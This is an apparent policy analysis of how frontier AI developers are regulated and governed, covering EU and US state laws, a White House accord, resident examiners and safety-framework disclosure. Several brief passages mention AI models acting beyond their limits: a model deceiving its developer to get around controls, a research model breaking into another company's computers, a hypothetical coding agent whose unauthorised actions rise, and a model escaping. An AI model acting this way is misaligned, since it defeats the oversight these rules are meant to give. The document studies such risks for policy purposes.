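This choice matters more because IVOs would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

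IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Otherwise, a small IVO might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the immunity also means that a careless IVO would risk its licence but little of its own money. Weil's insurance proposal tries to avoid this weakness. If Congress keeps the immunity, it should at least have the department assign IVOs to companies.

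### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed in the 2026 session. According to Weil, it would have protected developers from liability for harm if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. A lenient verifier would have been especially valuable to developers under the bill, since its certificate would have kept them out of court.

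Connecticut enacted a more cautious version in May 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for a pilot, and a research institute will evaluate the results, according to a summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year project, and the audit firm BABL AI says it will start on 1 July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part. Certification would help them in court, but a judge could still decide that a certified product was unsafe.

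The pilot could also test the main objection to IVOs. The department could let half of the participating companies choose their verifiers, randomly assign verifiers to the rest, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests in both groups. There may be too few volunteers for a firm conclusion, but if the verifiers chosen by companies missed far more faults than the assigned ones, other states would have a good reason to assign verifiers.

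## Regulatory scrutiny: present rules and proposals for integrated developers

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, but large developers must follow the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. From January 2027, they must also follow New York's RAISE Act. All three laws require developers to assess and report severe risks, but none requires an official to approve a general-purpose model before the company starts using it.

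### One company in several roles

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company can have more than one role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. A system provider does the same with a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that changes another company's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a model provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safety features usually takes far less than that, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. An integrated developer remains the provider of its own model however small the change, so it can't use this gap.

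Google could hold three of these roles for Gemini, and the duties add up.

| Role | Main duties | When Google would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model, explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it, and summarise its training data. For the most capable models, also test for severe risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents | It trains Gemini and puts it on the market |
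| System provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, also show that the product meets detailed requirements before sale | It offers the Gemini app |
| Deployer | For high-risk uses, follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | Its recruiters use Gemini to screen applicants |

The high-risk duties start later than the duties on models.

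One of these duties requires a model provider to explain its model to the firms that build on it, so that they know what they are getting. This achieves much less when one company fills both roles, because when Google builds on Gemini, one part of Google explains the model to another. The Act's drafters anticipated this, since their definition of a firm that builds on a model expressly includes one that is "vertically integrated".

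EU lawmakers responded to integration mainly by changing who supervises it. National authorities usually oversee AI products, but the Commission's AI Office can oversee a product if the same company made both the product and its underlying model. One regulator can then trace a fault from the product back to the model's training. This is among the few rules anywhere that depend on whether a company is integrated, but it doesn't give integrated companies any extra duties.

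### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The EU AI Act leaves companies to decide how to organise their safety work. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific about models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

Signatories to the Code have to decide who oversees these risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors the managers, and who assures the board that the process works. They also have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This structure is close to the three lines model and has the same weakness, because a company can follow the Code without giving any reviewer the power to refuse a launch.

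The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the model. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a great deal while the field has only a few hundred specialists.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that signatories also define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds Meta, which must show compliance in another way.

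Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a complicated case. For models put on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

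### California and New York

The two state laws have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report before releasing a new frontier model.

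| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration with the state | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Confidential summaries every three months |
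| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. The state laws probably influence developers more through embarrassment and the threat of a lawsuit than through fines.

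The confidential summaries are still an important advance, because a company has to tell the state about the risks of models it may never release. The safety framework must also explain how the company deals with the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. But the state receives only a summary, and neither law requires the company to hand over the underlying test results or gives an outsider the job of checking the summary.

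### What rules triggered by release miss

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report is due at release, even if staff have already used the model for months. A company must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper found no definition of "extensively" in either law. The hypothetical company in the earlier sections could let 50 engineers use its coding agent every day and claim that this use wasn't extensive.

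Gradual changes are also easy to miss. Both state laws require developers to say which model changes they will disclose, but let them choose the criteria. The EU's Code requires an updated report after a material change, such as access to additional tools, but the company also judges what is material. At the hypothetical company, ten small updates raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 2% to 12%. If the company called each update immaterial, none would need a separate disclosure. The next quarterly summary might mention the rise, but only if its author compared the model with a much earlier version.

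Officials may also not know what to ask for, because a model that only staff can use produces no customer complaints, outside tests or press coverage. Kwon and Casper describe a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know that the developer had something worth requesting. The bill would also ban developers that hadn't complied from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could run a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban.

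The EU Act may reach further, because it covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", and a model built into such a system should count as being on the market. The exemption for scientific research is narrow, and Kwon and Casper don't think it covers using a model to speed up commercial AI development. No court has tested this interpretation. Even so, they expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety process for internal models, because the Code requires the detailed report only when a company puts a model on the market. If building a model into an internal system counts as putting it on the market, the Code should require the detailed report then too. The Commission could remove the uncertainty by publishing its view on this question.

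Incident reports cover internal use, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, though it also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It might not cover a research model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

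Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does instead of what the company calls it. A model would count as deployed if staff rely on it for important work or if it can reach sensitive systems, so the coding agent would clearly qualify. Regulators would still need the company to tell them what the agent was doing. Another option is to start the duties once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. Computing use is easier to verify, but a harmless translation tool with many users could reach the threshold before a dangerous agent with only a few.

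### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems. Because the monitoring covers training, the accord applies to models before their release. But none of the layers expressly gives the team, the auditor or the committee the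 power to hold a model back.

The accord is voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals can test one another's public products and may be willing to report any faults they find. But they are badly placed to police the internal phase, which existing laws cover least, because they can't see one another's internal models.

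The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team reports to the people it checks |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must end |
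| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the roadmap may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The companies set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and still not receive the auditor's first findings until two years later, after several new models. The companies also made no firm commitment on the board committee's meeting. They "will aim" for it, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

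The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they might audit against. This could work well if the companies let the auditors criticise the draft standards. If they don't, an auditor may end up confirming that a company meets whatever standard it chose for itself.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its leaders have warned companies that they won't tolerate late notification of incidents, and one of them is building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has until 12 February 2027, soon after the January deadlines, to settle the government's approach. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on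 super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) says the signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps". The case for codifying them will be much stronger if the companies miss their own deadlines.

### Government access before release

The federal government has shown more power over releases than the accord suggests. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release and to prepare for classified tests.

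Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare. He argues this at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounted to a licence, he argues, but OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary because it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. This seems to describe the GPT-5.6 launch accurately. It is harder to say how the system works now, because the administration completed the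 framework in August and hasn't published it.

Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have made approval mandatory without a new law or an existing power, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Export controls gave the administration an existing power, although Congress hadn't designed it for approving chatbots. A developer could challenge the controls in court, but a company that needs approval for its next model may not want to.

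The secrecy makes abuse easier. Conner imagines an administration giving early access to one political party and not the other, or delaying a model while it approves a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, which favours voluntary testing, warns that any federal choke point will become "a tool of political power". Their agreement is worth taking seriously because they come from different political directions.

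Secrecy also favours the largest developers, because start-ups can't plan for thresholds they haven't seen. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the framework at a White House meeting, while smaller labs objected that they couldn't read it.

The government may also lack the expertise to make these decisions. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government hadn't hired the necessary experts and was using an "almost vibes-based system". In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester who finds a fault in a favoured company's model may then face some of the same pressure as one inside the company.

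The arrangement leaves a large gap for integrated developers. It controls when the public can use a model, but no public information suggests that it controls when the developer's own staff can.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A regulator could supervise the developer as a whole. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025 and suggested that the law could identify such companies by their spending on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act would use a similar spending test along with a revenue test.

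Company-level supervision has a clear advantage for internal deployment because the duties apply whether or not a particular model counts as deployed. The regulator could ask for a list of every model in use, what each can access and who approved it. It could also examine matters that a report on one model wouldn't normally cover, such as whether the head of safety can bring concerns to the board.

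The main weakness is that spending is only a rough guide to danger. The law would not cover a small company that stripped the safeguards from a downloadable model, while a large company might have to pay for supervision of fairly harmless products. Company-level rules therefore need to be combined with rules about dangerous models, particularly those anyone can download.

Supervision could also give big companies an advantage over smaller rivals. A developer with $50 billion in revenue can easily employ 100 compliance staff, while one with $600 million might have to pay for them out of its research budget. A high spending threshold protects start-ups, but also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below it. Duties that increase in stages as spending rises would weaken that incentive.

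### Resident examiners

US bank regulators have long stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks. A similar arrangement for AI would put officials inside the company with access to its records and staff. Unlike the evaluators in OpenAI's November pilots, these officials would have a legal right to see what they asked for, and the company couldn't end their contract. Kwon and Casper mention the nuclear regulator's on-site inspectors as another precedent because those inspectors can follow a plant's monitoring data as it arrives.

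A resident examiner is probably the best way to oversee models that change every week. The examiner could sample updates that the company had only logged, and wouldn't have to wait for a 15-day report to learn that a research model had escaped.

Regulators can identify a problem and still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Examiners of AI companies need a rule about what happens when a company ignores their findings. For example, if a serious finding about a model stayed open for 30 days, the rule could automatically bar the company from giving that model more users or permissions.

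The government would find it hard to recruit enough examiners without leaving outside evaluators and its own testing centres short of staff. Ten examiners at each of the six companies that signed the accord would mean 60 people, a large share of the few hundred who do this work worldwide. Funding them would be easier. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $30 million, or $5 million per company, and the companies could afford a levy of that size.

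Resident examiners, like embedded evaluators, could lose their independence, so colleagues elsewhere should review their work. A sensible start would be to place two or three examiners at each of the most advanced companies and let them call in specialists when they find something worrying.

### Official approval at set transitions

Approval would turn some of a company's own review gates into legal ones. Officials would need to choose very few gates, because the hypothetical company alone had 20 transitions in a year. For the most capable models, good candidates are the move from isolated training to staff use and permission to change critical systems without supervision.

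A law would have to settle what happens when officials miss their deadline. A US drug company can normally begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but an overworked one will let dangerous applications through. Alternatively, the law could keep a model at its current stage until the regulator decides. That is safer for the public, but it lets officials block a company by doing nothing. For the few transitions that could cause a catastrophe, the stricter default seems better, provided the company can ask a court to order a decision.

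In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. Under the law, the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

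The wait of 60 to 90 days is especially relevant here because it applies to internal use, where the existing rules are weakest. It would be more than four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic already allows. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, the wait would take up between 55% and 82% of the cycle. Researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait, so progress would slow by less than those percentages. Someone would have to define "much stronger", and a developer might try to avoid the wait by making several smaller improvements. Comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait would make it harder to avoid the wait this way.

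David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to a December article in Axios, *AI leaders beg*. He was accusing established companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors. There is some basis for this suspicion, because Anthropic has already promised embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and a law would impose on its rivals burdens that it has chosen to accept. Anthropic could also influence where the thresholds are set.

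However, the waiting period would burden the leading companies most. A developer with the strongest model would have to wait two or three months to use its advantage while the others caught up. The wait would not apply to start-ups that build products on other companies' models. The plan would look much more like regulatory capture if it required expensive licences for small developers, or if companies chose the evaluators and wrote the tests. A legislature can reduce the risk by publishing the thresholds, keeping them high, and not letting the industry select its own examiners. The same concern applies to the present federal framework, which large companies accepted at a private meeting and smaller ones can't read.

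### Equal access for rival applications

Competition rules could restore some of the outside scrutiny that disappears when a developer builds its own products. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to ban model providers from discriminating against competing applications in price, speed or quality. Under their proposal, a provider also couldn't cut off a customer for being a competitor, or use that customer's data to build a copy of its product. They compare these restrictions to the rules that once made railways and telephone companies serve everyone on fair terms.

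In Europe, the Digital Markets Act bans some large platforms from favouring their own services, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI. An application maker therefore can't yet rely on it for access to a model.

An equal-access rule would probably help safety a little. If independent coding companies could rely on access to Claude, more of them would survive, and they might find faults that Anthropic's product team had missed. But like other outside buyers, they would have little reason to look for severe risks and would see a model only once it went on sale. The rule might give a company another reason to keep its best model for internal use.

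The rule could also hinder safety measures, because developers sometimes need to refuse a customer or let a few trusted users try a model first. An exception for safety would solve this, but a company could use it as an excuse to exclude a rival. Requiring every applicant, including the company's own product team, to meet the same written security conditions would make this harder. Anthropic could then have cut off Windsurf for failing a security check, but not merely because OpenAI might buy it.

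### Splitting the company

The most drastic proposal is to force a developer to separate its model business from its applications. One precedent dates from 1906, when Congress banned US railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that also owned coal mines could treat competing mines unfairly. An AI company under a similar rule could sell access to a model or sell applications, but not both.

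This would remove a developer's incentive to favour its own products, and officials wouldn't have to check thousands of decisions about price and speed. But it would give up the main benefits of integration, such as the heavier early investment that Xu and colleagues find in their economic model and the speed with which OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o.

The safety benefit of forced separation is doubtful. Separate ownership didn't prevent Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, and a model developer with no products would still use its models for research and write its own tests. Courts are reluctant to order companies broken up even on competition grounds. In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Forced separation is therefore a poor first choice for controlling severe risks, though it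 may deserve consideration if equal access rules fail to protect competition.

### Which rules depend on integration

Most of these rules and proposals would apply to a capable or large developer whether or not it made its own products.

| Rule or proposal | What brings a company under it | Does integration matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on the most capable models | Computing power or capability | No |
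| AI Office supervision of products | The same company made the model and the product | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | Only for the duties on internal use |
| White House accord | The company's signature | No |
| Federal access before release | Apparently capability, but the thresholds are secret | No |
| Company-level supervision | Spending or revenue | No |
| Resident examiners | Size or capability | No |
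| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to build the next one | Only for internal use |
| Equal access | Selling a model while competing with the customers who buy it | Yes |
| Forced separation | Owning both businesses | Yes |

The proposals that apply only to integrated developers mainly address competition and would do the least about severe risks. A safety law probably doesn't need integration as a trigger, because almost every frontier company lets its staff use its own model, which makes it both developer and deployer. A law that covered developers by size and capability would reach nearly all the integrated developers that could cause a catastrophe, while leaving out a small company with its own translation model.

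Integration is more useful for deciding what evidence the law should require. When a developer is the only deployer of its model, officials cannot ask a separate firm what it found when using the model. California and New York could require these developers to submit the test results behind each quarterly summary, and could have an outside body repeat a random sample of the tests. This would cost far less than approving every transition, and it would let officials check what companies tell them about models that only their staff can use.

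## Publishing how the company is governed

Officials may be able to demand a developer's test results, but customers, journalists and most employees have to rely on what the company publishes. Even a legally required safety framework can run to dozens of pages without explaining who could stop a launch.

### What to publish

A useful disclosure lets outsiders draw conclusions that the company might not like. It should cover at least six subjects.

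| What the company publishes | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| Who decides at each phase transition | Who is responsible for a bad approval, and which transitions have no review gate |
| Who can refuse, and who can overrule a refusal | Whether a launch needs the reviewers' consent or only their advice |
| The members of each committee, with their other jobs and financial interests | Who might lose money or a job by refusing |
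| The auditors and the main terms of their contracts | How easily the company could silence or replace a critical auditor |
| The number of reviews, refusals, delays, overruled refusals and skipped reviews | Whether reviewers use their powers, and whether management respects them |
| Changes since the last version, with dates, reasons and who approved them | Whether the company loosened a rule shortly before it would have held up a model |

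The first two subjects need only a few lines. The hypothetical company could write that its coding agent gains no new permission until the risk officer consents, and that only the board committee can overrule a refusal. An outsider could infer that the chief executive can't grant the permission alone. If the company wrote instead that "leadership approves major changes after consulting safety experts", an outsider couldn't tell whether the experts' objections would stop a change.

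Refusal counts are harder to interpret. The hypothetical company holds ten reviews a year, including its four audits. If a careful reviewer would refuse one proposal in ten, the company would still have about a 35% chance of a year with no refusals, so one such year is weak evidence about how careful its reviewers are. Over four years and 40 reviews, the chance of no refusals falls to about 1.5%, and a company that still reported zero would need to explain why.

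A low number of refusals might have a good explanation, since engineers who expect a refusal may withdraw a weak proposal or fix it first. The company should therefore also publish how many proposals reviewers sent back or approved with conditions, and how long each delay lasted. OpenAI hasn't revealed the length of the two delays that its safety committee formally requested. Skipped reviews are easier to interpret, because even one shows that somebody was able to skip a review.

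A record of rule changes is most useful when published alongside the results the rules apply to. Suppose that in February the hypothetical company raises its trigger for an internal review from a three-point worsening in a safety score to a five-point worsening, and in March it logs an update that worsens the score by four points. Anyone with both versions of the rule and the March result could see that the old rule would have required a review.

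### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It contains detailed risk tiers and a general description of the company's security, but much less about who makes decisions.

| Subject | Rating | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides at each transition | Vague | A model within acceptable risk levels "may be approved" for internal use, with no approver named |
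| Who can refuse or overrule | Absent | Only a reference to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework |
| Committee members and their interests | Absent | Committees and job titles, but no names |
| Auditors and contract terms | Vague | OpenAI "may" seek input from independent evaluators, with no names or terms |
| Refusals and exceptions | Absent | No counts, and no promise to publish any |
| Changes since the last version | Present | A promise to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days |

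The gaps don't show that OpenAI has broken a law, because it wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, not this checklist. The framework also goes beyond the checklist by naming the legal entities responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC under Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU Code, so regulators know which company to pursue.

Some of the missing information is in OpenAI's other documents. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to that framework, OpenAI's leadership decides on deployments and a board committee oversees those decisions. But the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

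The new framework is less clear about internal use. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around the company's oversight. An outsider can't tell which cases those are, or whether the framework always applies when staff start using a model.

OpenAI could fill two of the gaps with records it already promises to keep. When it accepts a model's remaining risks, OpenAI writes down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. If it published those conditions, outsiders could notice when one occurred. OpenAI also assesses its framework at least once a year and, for the EU Code, draws up a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing those failures, which are the exceptions outsiders would most want to know about.

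### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a framework. It covers many of the same topics as OpenAI's, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and the response to safety incidents. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also has an older framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which names the officials and bodies that approve certain decisions. Readers who want to know how the company is run can compare Anthropic's two frameworks.

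Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less clear about who makes decisions. Version 3.1, from April, requires approval before an external deployment or a high-risk internal one if the model has reached certain capability levels. Requiring approval at these points is sensible, but the framework doesn't identify the "appropriate governance function" that gives it. Its governance section is a single paragraph. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds limited external accountability.

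Google names at least one deciding body outside the safety framework. In its annual update on responsible AI, it explains that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). The safety framework could repeat this in one sentence, but outsiders would still need to know who sits on the forum and whether it could block a release that senior executives wanted.

Google DeepMind does better on past versions. Its website lists all four versions, starting with the one from May 2024, and summarises what changed in the latest. The governance section of version 3.1 names none of the three councils that an earlier version gave as examples of approving bodies, although the company's summary of changes describes that section as an addition.

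### Two indices that grade companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

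| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the governance grade may depend more on how a company treats employees who raise concerns than on whether its board can stop a launch. The grade for safety frameworks depends partly on who can stop a launch. The experts criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends removing that power. The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

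*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the whole business of making and selling a model. In the first edition, for example, one indicator was whether a company disclosed the wages it paid people to prepare its data. A company could therefore earn many points without disclosing who can block a launch, so the total score is a poor guide to governance.

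For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their main models. Stanford CRFM's team prepared the other six, including the one on Anthropic. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 and presents this as a sign of growing secrecy. Some of the fall may be real, but the two averages aren't fully comparable, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time.

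Neither index reliably distinguishes a secretive company from a badly run one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this and says it must also assume that official reports are truthful. That is a large assumption, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. A low grade for a Chinese company could therefore reflect a different legal system as well as poor safety work.

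Some indicators don't measure openness. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its governance and still disagree with that statement.

The grades are more informative when the experts have evidence from outside the company. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company. An index based only on the policy would not have included this enforcement.

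### What an auditor wasn't allowed to see

An audit report can mislead readers who don't know what the company withheld from the auditor. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators use the same standard, readers can compare conditions at different companies.

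The subjects of the declined requests matter more than their number. If a company approves nine of an auditor's 12 requests but declines the three for records of how staff use the model, the auditor can't support any conclusion about internal deployment.

A list of declined requests can also understate how much a company withholds, because an auditor who expects a refusal may not ask. Before negotiating with the company, the auditor could write down what it would ideally examine, then publish that list with the final report.

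The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a more serious gap, because a reassuring public report could omit Transluce's most worrying finding. OpenAI could let Transluce publish at least the number and severity of the withheld findings. That would reveal very little about the models, and readers would know the public report was incomplete.

Companies should also disclose the terms on which their auditors work, but few do. The Future of Life Institute asked about evaluators' financial ties to each company and whether the evaluators depended on its business. Its experts found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish.

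OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal deployment. The external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which the experts criticised. Another company may finish testing just as late and attract less criticism by not answering. Graders could reduce this incentive by giving separate marks for the practice and for disclosing it, and by treating a missing answer as no better than a bad one.

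### Objections to publishing

A company can depart from its official structure, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested GPT-4 in India. Even an honest description of the structure can go out of date. OpenAI's May framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. Two months later, the company reportedly disbanded the Preparedness team, though OpenAI denies this.

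An outside auditor can compare the published structure with the company's records. Suppose the hypothetical company bypassed the named decision-maker in 4 of its 20 transitions. An auditor who checked five transitions at random would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one bypass. The auditor should draw the sample from the deployment records, not from a list that management prepared.

Employees can also help if they know the rules. One of OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test from an employee who recognised it as a breach. Publishing the rules makes someone more likely to notice when the company ignores them, and a whistleblowing policy gives that person a way to report it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy when the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies.

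Disclosure could also help attackers, who could learn what triggers the company's alarms, or rivals, who might infer from a refusal that a new model has problems. But little of the checklist requires such details. OpenAI discloses in its framework that it encrypts its models' weights and requires several people to approve access, which reassures customers without showing attackers how to get around these protections. A company can publish refusals as yearly totals, so that rivals learn about a delay too late to make much use of it. Naming committee members exposes them to some risk of harassment, but companies already publish the names of their directors.

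More sensitive material, such as the test results behind each refusal, can go into a confidential annex for regulators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure, which can't build public trust by itself. This is a good reason to limit the annex. The public version should at least list the annex's contents and name the agency that received it. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that a court could later check that it had the original.

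Companies can rewrite voluntary documents that become inconvenient. OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 it changed its framework so that it would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Some changes are reasonable, because early frameworks were partly guesswork, but a company under pressure can also weaken its commitments and describe the change as an improvement.

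Dated versions make this much harder to hide, though they don't prevent it. Someone outside the company should also keep copies, since the company could replace an old file without telling anyone. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside archive, keeps dated captures of OpenAI's web page about its governance framework. Between 18 and 21 July 2026, the only change it found was a new link to a recent article. That change is minor, but the captures show that outsiders can check for quiet changes with little effort. The archive would be more useful if it also captured the framework itself, which contains the rules.

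### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The Future of Life Institute hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will create reputational pressure on companies to improve. There is some evidence that grading makes companies disclose more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score on the same 100 indicators rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in a follow-up six months later. The follow-up covered 14 developers instead of 10, so part of the rise may come from the newcomers.

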